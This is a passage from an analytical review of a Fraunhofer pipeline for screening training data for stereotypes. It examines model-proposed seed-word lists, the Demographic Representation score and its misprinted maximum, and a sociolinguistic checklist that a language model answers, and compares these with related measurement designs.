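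Readers can also challenge written rules. In the prompt for choosing replacement words, one worked example recommends replacing "Buddhist" with "Jewish" in "The Buddhist monk meditated daily" because the result flows well. Judaism has no monastic orders, so the example could teach a model to put fluency before sense. Anyone who reads the prompt can object to this problem and fix it, whereas a bias inside a model's overall verdict is much harder to find.

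### Bias and error in narrow answers

A narrow question can still get a biased answer. Ashwin and colleagues gave their models narrow, carefully defined codes, yet the models' errors depended on who was speaking. Törnberg found dialect penalties in answers to yes-or-no questions. In *BLUEX v2* (2026), a model graded exam answers against yes-or-no criteria, and its main error was accepting what human graders rejected. Such leniency becomes differential error if it occurs more often with texts about one group. Rewording the question may not help, because biases in model-made labels keep the same direction across datasets and prompts, according to the survey *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026).

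The questions in the Fraunhofer pipeline are also not fully separate, because Llama sees the whole sentence and answers all ten at once. An offensive description can therefore influence its answer about the label. In their earlier study, Görge and colleagues tried splitting the questions between two prompts. Llama 3.3 70B did about as well as with one prompt, but a smaller Llama model did much worse on some questions, so they kept the single prompt. *LLMs can Perform Multi-Dimensional Analytic Writing Assessments* (2025) found that models grading student essays tended to agree more with human graders when they assessed each criterion separately. With a capable model, separate prompts may be worth the extra model calls.

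Small errors also add up. Of Llama's ten answers, two copy words from the sentence and eight choose from fixed options. In the earlier study, which used a slightly different set of questions, its average accuracy was 81%. If all eight answers had that accuracy and were independent, the chance that all were right would be

$$0.81^8 \approx 0.19.$$

If Llama's answers were independent, only 19% of sentences would have no errors. In practice errors cluster, because when Llama picks the wrong category label, its other answers describe the wrong words. More than 19% of sentences therefore have no errors, but the rest have more errors on average than they would if the answers were independent.

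A weighted score can tolerate some wrong answers. On average, 6.5 of the eight answers are right, an error in an answer with a small weight barely matters, and errors in opposite directions cancel out. An error changes the outcome only if it moves the score across the threshold. If the threshold is 0.65 and one wrong answer lowers the score by 0.1, code still removes a sentence that should score 0.80, because it gets 0.70, but keeps one that should score 0.70, because it gets 0.60.

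In the earlier study, the scores based on Llama's answers differed from those based on human answers by 0.03 on average. Although this is small on a scale from 0 to 1, it is nearly a quarter of the range covered by the paper's example sentences, which score between 0.50 and 0.63. The later pipeline stretches the scale to make scores easier to read, which enlarges the errors as well as the differences between sentences.

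Systematic errors do not cancel out. Let the score be $S = \beta_0 + \sum_i \beta_i a_i$, where $a_i$ is the correct answer to question $i$, coded as 0 or 1, and $\beta_i$ is its weight. If $e_{i,g}$ is the average amount by which the model's answer exceeds the correct one in sentences about group $g$, the model's errors shift the average score of group B relative to group A by

$$\sum_i \beta_i\,(e_{i,B} - e_{i,A}).$$

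If a score combines eight questions weighted 1/8 each, and on every question the model gives a wrong "yes" for 5 more sentences in every 100 about B than about A, B's scores will be 0.05 too high on average relative to A's. Adding more questions with the same bias would make the random errors smaller relative to the score, but the gap would stay at 0.05.

*ListQA* (2026) shows both effects. A model marked 3,313 items in lists that other models had written, and it agreed with people on 92.8% of them. Most of the disagreements averaged out, so its scores for whole lists had a correlation of 0.965 with scores based on human marks. But averaging did not remove the model's strictness, and its scores were slightly too low for all three models that wrote the lists.

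The choice of theory also brings in assumptions. In the earlier version of the scoring, "Men get hungry when they work hard" and "All Black people are thugs, you shouldn't trust them" both got 0.629. Both attribute a lasting trait to a whole group in the same grammatical form, and the score did not depend on what the trait was. The researchers later added a question about whether the description is negative, neutral or positive, although they had warned in the earlier study that such a question goes beyond linguistics and could let in model bias. Questions about form alone leave less room for the model's opinions, but they cannot separate a harmless generalisation from a vicious one.

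### Labelling functions, checklists and rule-based rewards

Other designs limit the model in similar ways. A labelling function is a small rule or program that gives a text a label or abstains. In data programming, people write many of these functions, and a statistical model estimates how reliable each one is from how often they agree. In *DALL* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a language model helps write the functions in a form that non-programmers can read. One rule treats "agree with" as a sign of support, and another treats "not" followed by "agree with" as a sign of opposition. People can accept or change the phrases and rules the model suggests, and they also review uncertain cases, such as texts on which the functions disagree.

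Huang, Qiu and Sala gave the model more of the work in *Codifying the Judge* (2026). Their system, PAJAMA, decides which of two answers to a question is better (an early version appeared in *Time To Impeach LLM-as-a-Judge*, 2025). Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 80 short programs based on ten human-written rubrics, and the votes of the best programs decide the result. In the Fraunhofer work, people write the rules and models apply them to every sentence, whereas in PAJAMA a model writes the rules, including the weights inside each program, and code applies them. Across five datasets, the programs matched the reference preferences 78.1% of the time, compared with 85.7% for GPT-5 Thinking.

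The programs were readable but still biased. Huang and colleagues took pairs of answers of equal quality and added irrelevant gendered phrasing to one of them. This flipped the programs' verdict in 7.7% of cases, compared with 1.0% for Qwen2.5-14B, an ordinary model judge. The altered answer won 46% of the time with the programs and 5% with Qwen, but that comparison is harder to interpret, because a judge indifferent to the phrasing would choose it about half the time. After a coding agent edited the programs to correct for known biases, the flip rate fell to 3.7%, but answers with added formatting, such as emojis, won slightly more often than before. Even before the edits, the order of the two answers did not affect the programs' verdicts, because each program scores the answers separately. Swapping the order changed Qwen's verdict 40% of the time.

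A model can assess every text by answering a checklist of yes-or-no questions, which fixes what it looks for. For *OpenBioRQ* (2026), a benchmark of unsolved biomedical questions, models first scored answers on a few abstract dimensions. Replacing these with a checklist for each question, fixed before grading began, raised the correlation between different models' scores from 0.35 to 0.82. The benchmark does not yet have a comparison with human experts, and the models may agree because they share the same errors. *LLMs can Perform Multi-Dimensional Analytic Writing Assessments* found that models agree with each other more than with people.

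How well language models agree with human graders varies by question. *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (2026) found that replacing one human rater with the best language model did not lower the group's agreement on 91 of 103 essay-scoring criteria. The paper still calls for human review whenever the task, question or subject is new.

OpenAI's rule-based rewards, which Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, described, are an earlier design close to the Fraunhofer score. The researchers wanted to train a chatbot to refuse dangerous requests politely and to answer harmless ones. They broke this down into yes-or-no statements, such as whether a reply contains a short apology or judgmental language. A grading model estimates the probability that each statement is true, and a weighted sum of features based on these probabilities is added to the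 usual reward:

$$R_{\text{total}} = R_{\text{usual}} + \sum_i w_i\,\phi_i.$$

Here $\phi_i$ is a feature and $w_i$ its weight. People wrote rules about which combinations of features make a reply better or worse, and the researchers fitted the weights so that better replies got higher rewards. The Fraunhofer pipeline fits its weights to people's rankings of how strong different stereotypes are, so those people's views affect the score.

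Mu and colleagues observed that models are more accurate when they answer specific questions than when they rate a reply against a long policy. But narrow questions can still be hard for small models. The smallest grader they tested was right about the yes-or-no statements only 44% of the time, worse than a coin toss, while the largest reached 94%.

In human evaluations, the chatbot trained with these rewards gave safe replies 97% of the time and wrongly refused 3% of harmless requests. One trained on human ratings was always safe but refused 15% of harmless requests. These results compare the rewards with human feedback, not with a model asked for a single overall rating. Vague instructions cause problems for human annotators too. In one of the team's experiments, some annotators preferred replies with a US suicide hotline number, which doesn't help people in other countries.

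*SAVeR²* (2026) also uses a weighted sum of safety scores as a reward. Explicit scoring guidelines brought its grading model's scores closer to human ones, but giving one component four times the weight of the others made training unstable. Someone still has to choose the weights, even when each question is clear.

Few studies directly compare narrow questions with a single overall judgement, though Görge and colleagues come close. Adding Llama's questions to Qwen's verdict raised macro F1 from 65.6% to 72.0% on 134 real sentences. But Llama is ten times the size of Qwen, and the researchers used the threshold that worked best on those same sentences. They also do not report how well Llama does when asked only which sentences are stereotypes.

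None of these studies measured whether narrow questions reduce the difference in error between groups, which is the main reason to use such questions here. Researchers could test this with sentences that differ only in the group they mention. They would ask the same model the broad question and the narrow ones about each sentence, then compare how much the final decisions change with the group under each approach.

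## Word lists proposed by a model and checked by people

The Fraunhofer pipeline examines only sentences that contain a listed word, so the word lists determine what the later steps can find. Proposing these words fits the researchers' rule better than any other job the pipeline gives to a language model, because it meets both conditions.

Görge and colleagues wanted new lists because the existing ones had strange entries and gaps. Some gave "nurse" as a word for women, and one paired "cow" with "bull". Most covered only gender. One list for religion left out Buddhism and Hinduism, and nobody had published an extensive list for age.

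### Six criteria and a prompt

A word must meet six criteria to stay on a list:

1. It is a category label, so it refers to a group or to a person as a member of it.
2. It is correct English, including its spelling.
3. It is unambiguous within the attribute. "Monk" works as a word for men but not for Buddhists, because Christianity has monks too.
4. It carries no associations with jobs, traits or behaviour. This excludes "nurse" for women and "peaceful" for Buddhists.
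5. It is simple. Code might count "male developer" once as a phrase and again for the word "male".
6. It is not a personal name. "Markus" has Christian associations, but a man called Markus may not be a Christian.

The prompt turns these criteria into rules and adds examples of good and bad answers. For religion, the bad answers include "terrorist" for Muslims and "greedy" for Jews. But some of the good answers break the rules. The prompt recommends "monk", "nun" and "layman" for Buddhists, though the reviewer later rejected "monk" as ambiguous. Its definition of a category label also allows names such as "Laura", which one of its rules forbids. People wrote this prompt, so a model that follows it closely can give bad answers that don't come from the model's own bias.

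### From 4,500 words to 142 pairs

The procedure (Algorithm 1 in the paper) starts by running the same prompt several times, because a model's answers vary from run to run. Code merges the answers and removes duplicates. Extra prompts fill in missing counterparts, such as "groom" for "bride", and missing plurals. Code then counts how often each word occurs in a reference corpus, deletes the words that never occur, and ranks the rest. A person checks the words at the top of the ranking against the six criteria.

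For gender, Görge and colleagues ran the prompt 15 times and asked for 300 words each time, or 4,500 words for each sex. They tried two models and compared the results with a list of word pairs that Zhao and colleagues published in 2018. A reviewer had first applied the six criteria to that list, which reduced it from 222 pairs to 171.

| | Different words proposed | Reference words found |
|---|---|---|
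| GPT-4.1, female | 1,154 | 136 of 171 (80%) |
| GPT-4.1, male | 1,358 | 144 of 171 (84%) |
| Llama 3.3 70B, female | 589 | 90 of 171 (53%) |
| Llama 3.3 70B, male | 426 | 92 of 171 (54%) |

GPT-4.1 repeated itself less, which gave it more chances to produce a reference word. Only 11% of its male words were on the reference list, compared with 22% of Llama's. The researchers still had good reason to choose GPT-4.1, because it missed fewer good words, and a reviewer can delete bad words later but is unlikely to notice that good ones are missing.

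The researchers then ranked the pairs by how often the male word occurred in Small Heap, their test corpus of 50 million tokens from news, Wikipedia and other web pages, and ranked them again by the female word. Merging the top 300 from each ranking gave 324 pairs. The reviewer kept 142 of these, so more than half failed criteria that were in the prompt.

The final list contains about 56% of the reference words. According to Görge and colleagues, the missing reference words are rarer in Small Heap than the words the final list adds. This is unlikely to be true of every word, because the final list lacks "host" and "master", which are common in news text, but includes "ballerino" and "lineman". More likely, the reviewer rejected "host" because women are hosts too. But "host" had passed the review of the reference list under the same criteria, and "actor" and "hero" passed both reviews.

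The printed list also has two pairs reversed, with "bride" and "brides" in the position for male words. The correct pairs appear as well, so code that used the list as printed would count each word as both male and female.

### Why frequency failed for religion

Ranking by frequency works for gender because many of the most common gender words are pronouns, and "she" almost always refers to a woman or girl. Religion has no such words. When Görge and colleagues ranked the proposed words for Christians by their frequency in part of the FineWeb corpus, "community" came near the top and "protestant" much lower. A general word like "community" is common because people use it in many contexts, most of them unrelated to Christians. The ranking therefore favored words that the reviewer would have to reject.

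For age and religion, the researchers instead kept the words in the order GPT-4.1 produced them, and the reviewer saw the first 100 for each group. This showed the reviewer more specific words but also gave the model more influence. The reviewer never saw later words, and no reference list existed to show what was missing. If the model's first 100 words for Muslims covered everyday speech better than its first 100 for Hindus, the review would not reveal it.

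The final lists for age have 83 words for young people, 19 for the middle-aged and 81 for old people. The middle-aged list is short because few English words apply only to that group. For example, people can be parents for several decades, and some grandparents are 40. For religion, the lists range from 18 words for Buddhism to 75 for Islam.

### What the review caught and what it missed

The reviewer removed some bad suggestions. GPT-4.1 had proposed "European" for Christians, which would have counted every mention of the European Union as a mention of Christianity. It had also proposed "conservative" for Jews, but in a news corpus that word usually refers to politics rather than to Conservative Judaism. The reviewer also deleted "learner" from the words for young people and "respected" from those for old people, because these words are associated with the groups but don't refer to them.

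However, the printed list for old people still contains "crone", "geezer", "curmudgeon", "wrinkled" and "wrinkly". "Curmudgeon" describes a bad temper, a kind of trait that the fourth criterion excludes. "Venerable" and "sage" also remain, although they mean much the same as "respected". Insults can help find sentences to screen, since a sentence about "old geezers" deserves a closer look. But the pipeline also takes replacement words from these lists, and "crone" could make a harmless sentence insulting. Separate lists for finding and replacing words would avoid this problem.

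Ambiguous words are more of a problem for counting. "Middle" counts as a mention of middle-aged people, even in "the middle of the night". "Minor" and "primaries" count as mentions of young people, even when the text is about minor injuries or American primary elections. "Ancient" counts as a mention of old people, and "cardinal" and "shaker" as mentions of Christians. "Orthodox" is on the Christian list, although many Jews are Orthodox.

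Some names also remained on the lists. Görge and colleagues give "chaturvedi" as an example of a word removed because it is a name, but it is still on the printed list for Hinduism, along with the surnames "dwivedi" and "trivedi". The list for Judaism includes "cohen" and "levi", so an article about a Mr Cohen adds to the count for Jews whatever his religion. Any list of words for Christians has to include "christian", which is also a common first name.

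The printed lists omit some obvious words. The age lists contain neither "old" nor "young", presumably because most old things are not people. "Old people can't learn to use a computer" therefore contains no listed word, and the pipeline would never check it for a stereotype. Another of the pipeline's prompts includes both words among its candidates, so the printed lists may differ from those the code used. The printed lists for religion have "muslim" and "jew" but not "Muslims" or "Jews". The published description of the counting step mentions only comparing each word with the list. If the code does not also match plurals, it will miss many general statements about these groups, and stereotypes are often general statements.

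These mistakes show that a readable list is not always easy to check. One member of the research team did all the reviewing. Any fluent speaker can judge "boyfriend", but judging "pratyekabuddha" requires some knowledge of Buddhism. The reviewer deleted "manager" from the list for men but kept "menahel", Hebrew for a manager or school principal, on the list for Jews. Görge and colleagues acknowledge that more advice from linguists would improve the lists. The religion lists would also need people who know each faith.

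### Earlier research on seed words

For years, researchers have used lists like these to measure bias, and they call the entries seed words. In *Bad Seeds*, Antoniak and Mimno (2021) collected 178 such lists from 18 highly cited papers. Seven of the papers reused lists from earlier work, often because someone had already published them. One published list for ugliness contained "fat" and "wrinkled", so any measurement that used it would start from a stereotype. Görge and colleagues took several of their criteria from *Bad Seeds*, but their list for old people also includes "wrinkled".

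Most of the measurements in *Bad Seeds* rely on word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers so that words with similar uses get similar numbers. To measure bias against women, a researcher picks some words for women and calculates how close their numbers are to those of unpleasant words. Antoniak and Mimno did this with several published lists of words for women, using reviews of romance novels and reviews of history books and biographies. The results were much the same with every list for romance but varied widely for history and biography, so a researcher could find a difference between the genres with one list and none with another.

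They also tested how well pairs of lists separate the concepts they stand for, on a scale from 0 to 1. Two of the pairs were meant to separate women from men. The one with family words such as "sister" and "brother" scored 0.91, while the one that included "sororal" and "fraternal" scored 0.38. A pair of surname lists, one for Black Americans and one for white Americans, scored 0.05, partly because both lists included "Harris" and "Robinson".

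Other research supports the concern but suggests it doesn't apply equally to every list. *Measuring Fairness with Biased Rulers* (2021) names seed words, test sentences and the method of turning words into numbers as the three main choices that affect such measurements. *Wide range screening of algorithmic bias in word embedding models* (2019) compared many lists of positive and negative words and found that their results had an average correlation of 0.84, but a popular list of only 50 words sometimes gave misleading results. Those lists contain words for feelings rather than groups, so the finding is at best indirect evidence that longer lists of group words would also be more reliable.

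Unlike these methods, counting gives common words the most weight. When a researcher averages the numbers for all the words on a list, a rare word can matter as much as a common one. In a count, "crone" will hardly affect the number of mentions of old people, but "middle" could account for a large share of the mentions of middle-aged people.

Antoniak and Mimno recommend that researchers publish their lists, explain their choices and compare the results with those from alternative lists. The Fraunhofer team published its lists and its reasons, so outsiders can find the mistakes in them. It compared different lengths of the same list, but not lists compiled by different people.

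### Counting mentions

Once the lists exist, code counts how often the words for each group occur, and the Demographic Representation score (DR) summarises how uneven these counts are. With $M$ groups, where $c_g$ is the count for group $g$ and $C$ the total, it is

$$DR = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{g=1}^{M}\left|\frac{c_g}{C} - \frac{1}{M}\right|.$$

In Small Heap, code found 27,469 mentions of the five religions. An equal share would be 20%.

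| Group | Words on list | Mentions | Share | Difference from 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buddhism | 18 | 377 | 1.4% | −18.6 points |
| Christianity | 53 | 16,725 | 60.9% | +40.9 points |
| Hinduism | 33 | 724 | 2.6% | −17.4 points |
| Islam | 75 | 5,416 | 19.7% | −0.3 points |
| Judaism | 38 | 4,227 | 15.4% | −4.6 points |

The absolute differences add up to 81.8 points, and half of that gives a DR of 0.41. The score is the share of mentions that would have to switch to another group to make all the groups equal. Here, about 11,200 mentions of Christians would have to become mentions of the other four groups.

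The score is highest when every mention is of one group. That group then exceeds its equal share by $1 - 1/M$, and each of the other $M-1$ groups falls short by $1/M$, so

$$DR_{\max} = \frac{1}{2}\left[\left(1-\frac{1}{M}\right) + (M-1)\frac{1}{M}\right] = 1-\frac{1}{M}.$$

Görge and colleagues mistakenly print the maximum as $1/M$ instead of $1 - 1/M$. Both formulas give 0.5 for two groups, so the error doesn't show in the gender results. It does show for religion, which has five groups. The printed formula gives a maximum of 0.2, but the paper reports a score twice that, and the correct maximum is 0.8. For age, which has three groups, the reported score of 0.355 exceeds the printed maximum of 0.33, and the correct maximum is 0.67.

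The attributes have different maximum scores, which affects comparisons between them. Religion has the highest score of the three, but age is closest to its maximum, at 53%, compared with 51% for religion and 43% for gender. Görge and colleagues advise readers to take the different maximums into account.

The score comes from *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), a broad set of tests for language models, where it measures bias in the text a model writes. In one example, four generated sentences contain five male words and two female ones, for a DR of 0.214. Görge and colleagues apply the same formula to training data, but they use raw counts, whereas the original method adjusts for the length of each word list. They argue that English has more words for Christians than for Buddhists, and that an adjustment would hide this real difference.

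One advantage of raw counts is that adding rare words to a list hardly changes them. When the researchers cut each age list to its 19 most frequent words, DR changed by only 0.0083. But raw counts depend on which common words the criteria exclude. "Pastor" and "bishop" count as mentions of Christians, but the criterion against ambiguity excludes "monk", one of the most common words for Buddhists. An article about monks in a Thai temple may therefore be counted as not mentioning Buddhists.

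### Tests of the score

Görge and colleagues tested whether making a corpus more gender-neutral lowers DR. They used a version of Small Heap in which Bartl and Leavy had replaced gendered terms with neutral ones, and "he" and "she" with "they". DR for gender fell from 0.216 to 0.145, meaning the male share of mentions fell from about 72% to 65%.

This shows that DR can reflect a change in the balance of a corpus, but it does not measure how gendered the text is. If Bartl and Leavy had removed half of the male words and half of the female ones, DR would have stayed at 0.216. A corpus with a single "he" and a single "she" would get a perfect score of 0, so Görge and colleagues recommend reading the score together with the counts.

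They also tested how many words DR needs by calculating it with only the most frequent word for each group, then adding the next most frequent, and so on. For gender, each further word changed the score by less than 0.00001 once the lists had about 30 words. The scores for age and religion levelled off similarly. The pipeline still needs the longer lists, because a sentence that uses a rare word such as "octogenarian" can also contain a stereotype.

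A stable score can still be wrong. Because the most frequent words enter first, each new word tends to add less than the one before, and the curve flattens whether or not the words are right. If most uses of "middle" have nothing to do with age, counting them introduces an error near the start that stays in the score. The test also doesn't detect common words that are missing from the list.

### Equal shares or population shares

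DR treats equal shares as the goal, which follows from the researchers' definition of representation bias. Equal shares also have a practical justification, since a model needs enough text about a small group to learn about it. But the result depends on how people define the groups. Görge and colleagues describe their five religions as those with the most members worldwide, although Sikhism has more followers than Judaism. If they added Sikhism and the corpus never mentioned it, DR would rise from 0.41 to 0.47 without any change to the text.

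The alternative is to compare each group's share of mentions with its share of a population, which only requires replacing $1/M$ in the formula with the population share. Görge and colleagues suggest doing this where an imbalance is acceptable or even necessary. They treat the result as a measure of a different problem, which they call population bias.

The choice of target can change whether a group counts as overrepresented or underrepresented. If each religion should get an equal share of mentions, Small Heap mentions Jews slightly too rarely, at 15.4% instead of 20%. If shares should match the number of followers worldwide, it mentions them far too often, because Jews make up well under 1% of the followers of these five religions. Muslims get almost exactly an equal share of mentions but are about a third of the followers worldwide, so they are underrepresented by the second standard.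 Christians are overrepresented by both standards, but they would be underrepresented if the target were the population of the United States, where they outnumber the other four groups by roughly twelve to one.

Published studies choose different targets. *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* (2025) compares datasets with American population statistics, but uses equal shares for attributes such as age and body type, for which it found no reliable figures. *Laissez-Faire Harms* (2024) divides a group's share of the characters in model-written text by its share of a comparison population, so a ratio of 1 means the two shares match. The comparison is mostly with the US census, but with Wikipedia for people of Middle Eastern and North African descent. The paper treats a group's census share as a minimum, because text that deliberately gave underserved groups more room would exceed it.

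A person has to choose between these targets, because they serve different purposes. A developer who wants a model to answer questions about Hinduism and Christianity equally well has reason to aim for more equal amounts of text about each. One who wants the model's stories to resemble life in a particular country needs the text to match that country's population shares. A swap or removal that brings the data closer to one target may move it further from another.

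### Words are not people

Even with a perfect list, word counts include only the identities that writers mention. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* warns that these counts can be unreliable because writers mention some identities more readily than others. Someone might write "a male nurse" but just "a nurse" when the nurse is a woman, so only the man's sex is counted. Age probably has the same problem, since writers often call someone elderly or a teenager but rarely mention that a person is 45.

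Ambiguous words are easier to deal with, though the solution may require another model. In *Bias Analysis and Mitigation through Protected Attribute Detection and Regard Classification*, Udagawa, Zhao and colleagues (2025) used 97 keywords for groups defined by attributes such as race, religion and disability. Plain matching counted "a blind date" as a reference to blindness and "Asian cuisine" as a reference to Asian people. They wrote a short definition for each keyword and had Mixtral-8x22B, Mistral's open model, label whether the keyword had that meaning in a sample of 1,000 sentences. They then trained a small classifier on these labels, which could check millions of sentences with little compute.

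The small classifier agreed moderately well with Mixtral, with an average kappa of about 0.59. People labelled some sentences for a few of the attributes, and they agreed with each other about as well as they agreed with the models, with values between 0.56 and 0.70. The models were about as consistent as people on those attributes, but some uses are unclear even to people. Udagawa and colleagues also report that the classifier still performs poorly on several attributes, so its errors may not fall equally on all groups.

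This uses a curating model in a step that the Fraunhofer researchers had done without one. It would still fit their rule, because the question is narrow, people wrote the definitions and people can check the answers. Plain matching avoids the model's bias but makes errors of its own, which also differ between groups. For example, "she" is almost never a false match, while "middle" often is. A developer could choose between the two methods by having people check a sample of matches for every group and comparing the error rates.

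Even with correct counts, DR would not show how a text describes a group, because it gives negative and positive mentions the same weight. Udagawa and colleagues found that more than 20% of mentions of white people in sentences from Common Crawl were negative, a much higher rate than for the other racial and ethnic groups they compared.

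## Classifying the wording of stereotypes with categories from sociolinguistics

In the Fraunhofer pipeline, Llama answers questions about the wording of suspect sentences. Most of these questions come from the Social Categories and Stereotypes Communication (SCSC) framework. Beukeboom and Burgers (2019) put this framework together in *How stereotypes are shared through language*, using experiments from psychology and communication research.

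Beukeboom and Burgers wanted to explain how large numbers of people come to hold the same stereotypes, which psychologists had mostly studied as beliefs in individual minds. They argue that a stereotype affects how people word their sentences, often without their noticing. The wording then conveys the stereotype to others, who go on to talk the same way.

### How wording spreads a stereotype

Wording can affect three beliefs about a social category. Entitativity is the extent to which people see the category as a unified group instead of a loose set of individuals. Stereotype content is what they expect its members to be like. Essentialism is the extent to which they see those characteristics as permanent and the same in every situation. For example, people who live between 140 and 150 degrees east have almost no entitativity. If newspapers gave them a name and wrote about their habits, readers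 might start to see them as a group with a character of its own.

A speaker can describe the same event at different levels of generality. "This girl helped her mother yesterday" refers to one person on one occasion. "This girl is helpful" leaves out the occasion, and "Girls are helpful" also leaves out the individual. Someone who hears that a policeman was beating a man may or may not draw a conclusion about the police, but "Policemen are aggressive" states the conclusion without mentioning the event.

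Labels make the members of a group look more alike. Foroni and Rothbart showed people silhouettes of different body types, with or without labels such as "anorexic" and "obese". With labels, people saw smaller differences between bodies in the same category and larger differences between categories.

Nouns have a stronger effect than adjectives. In experiments by Carnaghi and colleagues, people expected more typically Jewish habits of someone described as "a Jew" than of someone described as "Jewish". In another of their experiments, participants led to believe that athletic ability is genetic were more likely to describe a sporty person with the noun "athlete" than those led to believe that it comes from training. Even five- and seven-year-olds thought Rose's habit of eating carrots was more lasting if she was "a carrot eater" than if she "eats carrots whenever she can".

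Generic statements, which make a claim about a category as a whole, have the strongest effect. A single boy who doesn't play with trucks disproves "All boys play with trucks" but not "Boys play with trucks". In two series of experiments, preschool children and adults learned about an invented people called Zarpies from a picture book. Some heard "Zarpies hate ice cream" and others heard "This Zarpie hates ice cream". Those who heard the generic version were more likely to think the trait was innate and to expect it in other Zarpies. Parents who believed that Zarpies were a distinct kind of people also used more generic statements when discussing the pictures with their children.

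The description matters as well as the label. Semin and Fiedler's linguistic category model (1988) ranks descriptions from concrete to abstract. "She kicks him" describes an observable action, "She hates him" describes a state, and "She is aggressive" describes a trait that holds across situations. People tend to use abstract words for behaviour that fits a stereotype and concrete words for behaviour that doesn't, which is called the linguistic expectancy bias. For example, they may say that a woman "is emotional" but that a man "is crying".

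In the related linguistic intergroup bias, people use abstract words for the good deeds of their own group and the bad deeds of another. Research on northern and southern Italians found that this bias was stronger when people's own group was under threat. People also tend to explain behaviour that surprises them, as in "The man is crying because he has had a rough day". The explanation treats the man as an exception, so people can keep believing that men don't cry.

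Most of these experiments varied one feature at a time in an artificial sentence. In ordinary text the features occur together, and Beukeboom and Burgers suggest that one may compensate for another, for instance when a writer pairs a weak label with a strong description. They leave how the effects combine to future research, so anyone who adds the features into a single score has to make an assumption about it.

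### Eleven questions for a language model

The framework describes many kinds of biased wording. Görge and colleagues turned it into a checklist in February 2025, before they built the full pipeline. They kept only features that a reader can identify with little interpretation.

Their prompt has eleven questions. Two ask the model to copy out the category label and the sentence's claim about that category. The other nine each have a fixed set of possible answers. The table applies these nine to "Women can't drive in the rain", which the researchers use to explain the theory, and to "For once, Anna hit the kerb because it was raining", which was written for contrast.

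| Question | Possible answers | "Women can't drive in the rain" | "For once, Anna hit the kerb…" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a category label? | yes, no | yes ("women") | yes ("Anna") |
| Whom does it refer to? | generic target, specified target | generic | specified |
| What is its connotation? | negative, neutral, positive | neutral | neutral |
| What is its grammatical form? | noun, other | noun | other (a name) |
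| How general is it? | generic, subset, individual | generic | individual |
| What does the sentence describe? | situational behaviour, enduring characteristics, other | enduring | situational |
| How does it describe this? | abstract, concrete | abstract | concrete |
| Does it give an explanation? | yes, no | no | yes |
| Are there signal words? | typical, exceptional, none | none | exceptional |

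The sentences differ on every question except whether they contain a label and what its connotation is. "Women" is a plural noun without an article, so the claim covers the whole group. "Can't drive" presents the problem as a lasting inability and comes with no explanation, while the sentence about Anna gives the weather as the cause. According to the theory, the wording of the sentence about women makes them seem alike and makes bad driving seem part of their nature.

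Some of these answers are not obvious. The description counts as enduring because "in the rain" covers every rainy day rather than one specific situation. "Drive" is an action verb, which would normally make the description concrete, but the prompt counts statements that people "are not able to do something" as abstract.

Answering the question about what the sentence describes can also require knowledge of the world. "Women can't drive in Saudi Arabia" has almost the same grammar, but until 2018 it described a legal ban. A ban is something done to women, not a characteristic of theirs, so the right answer for a sentence from 2017 would be "other". That is also the answer for one of the prompt's worked examples, "Women can finally make their voices heard". The model has to know whether "can't" refers to an inability or a prohibition.

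The question about signal words has the least research behind it. Beukeboom and Burgers think it plausible that people use expressions such as "as always" and "unexpectedly" to show whether behaviour fits a stereotype, but note that nobody had studied this yet.

### Three reversed arrows

Görge and colleagues published a table of the indicators in which an arrow shows whether each answer strengthens or weakens a belief about the group. Two of the arrows point the wrong way. They mark situational behaviour as increasing essentialism and enduring characteristics as reducing it. Beukeboom and Burgers conclude the opposite, that describing a specific situation makes the behaviour look like a one-time event, while describing a trait makes it look permanent.

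A third arrow in the table has the same problem. It shows generic labels reducing essentialism, but in the Zarpie experiments generic labels increased it more than any other kind. The three arrows are probably mistakes, because the researchers' own summary of the theory links stereotypes to general statements about enduring characteristics. The table also correctly shows abstract wording increasing essentialism, and abstract wording usually goes with enduring characteristics.

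The errors don't affect the model's answers, since the prompt contains definitions but no arrows. They don't affect the final score directly either, because its weights come from people's rankings of stereotypes. But a developer who set weights by hand from the table would give the description of Anna's accident more weight than a claim about what women are like.

### The test on CrowS-Pairs

To test whether models can answer the questions, Görge and colleagues took sentences from CrowS-Pairs, a collection of 1,508 sentence pairs that crowd workers wrote for measuring bias in language models. One sentence in each pair expresses a stereotype about a disadvantaged group, and the other is a slightly altered version about a different group. The researchers used only the stereotypes, because the altered versions often make claims that nobody would make in practice. They also excluded sentences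 with known flaws, then chose 100 about race or gender.

Two annotators independently answered the questions for every sentence. Their agreement was almost perfect, with a kappa of 0.96 overall and 0.93 on whether descriptions were abstract or concrete, the question they disagreed on most. They then discussed their differences and agreed on one set of reference answers.

Five models answered the same questions. On average, GPT-4 was right 83% of the time and Llama 3.3 70B was right 81% of the time. The other three, Mixtral-8x7B, GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 8B, each averaged 67% or 68%.

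| Question | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-4 | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presence of a label | 94.5% | 96.7% | 89.0% |
| Generic or specified target | 86.8% | 92.3% | 75.8% |
| Connotation of the label | 74.7% | 80.2% | 57.1% |
| Grammatical form of the label | 90.1% | 87.9% | 83.5% |
| Generality of the label | 81.3% | 86.8% | 73.6% |
| Situational or enduring content | 75.8% | 74.7% | 57.1% |
| Abstract or concrete wording | 71.4% | 67.0% | 56.0% |
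| Explanation | 78.0% | 73.6% | 57.1% |
| Signal words | 72.5% | 83.5% | 54.9% |

The models answered questions about the label more accurately than questions about the description. Llama 3.3 70B averaged 85% on the five label questions and 74% on the four description questions, while Llama 3.1 8B averaged 76% and 56%. Part of this gap arises because one mistake about the description can count as four. A model that wrongly answers "other" when asked what the sentence describes has to answer "not applicable" to the next three questions.

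The accuracies for the presence of a label are the highest in the table but the least informative, because every sentence in the test had a label. A program that always answered "yes" would have scored 100%. The models' errors on this question were either missed labels or answers in the wrong format. The test could not measure how often the models report a label where there is none.

The sample was also small. The percentages fit 91 scored sentences rather than 100 (94.5% is 86 of 91), and an accuracy of 75% on 91 sentences has a margin of error of

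$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.75 \times 0.25}{91}} \approx 0.09,$$

or nine percentage points either way. The differences between GPT-4 and Llama 3.3 70B on single questions therefore mean little, but the gap between large and small models is too wide and too consistent to be chance. The researchers ran each model once, at a setting that lets answers vary from run to run.

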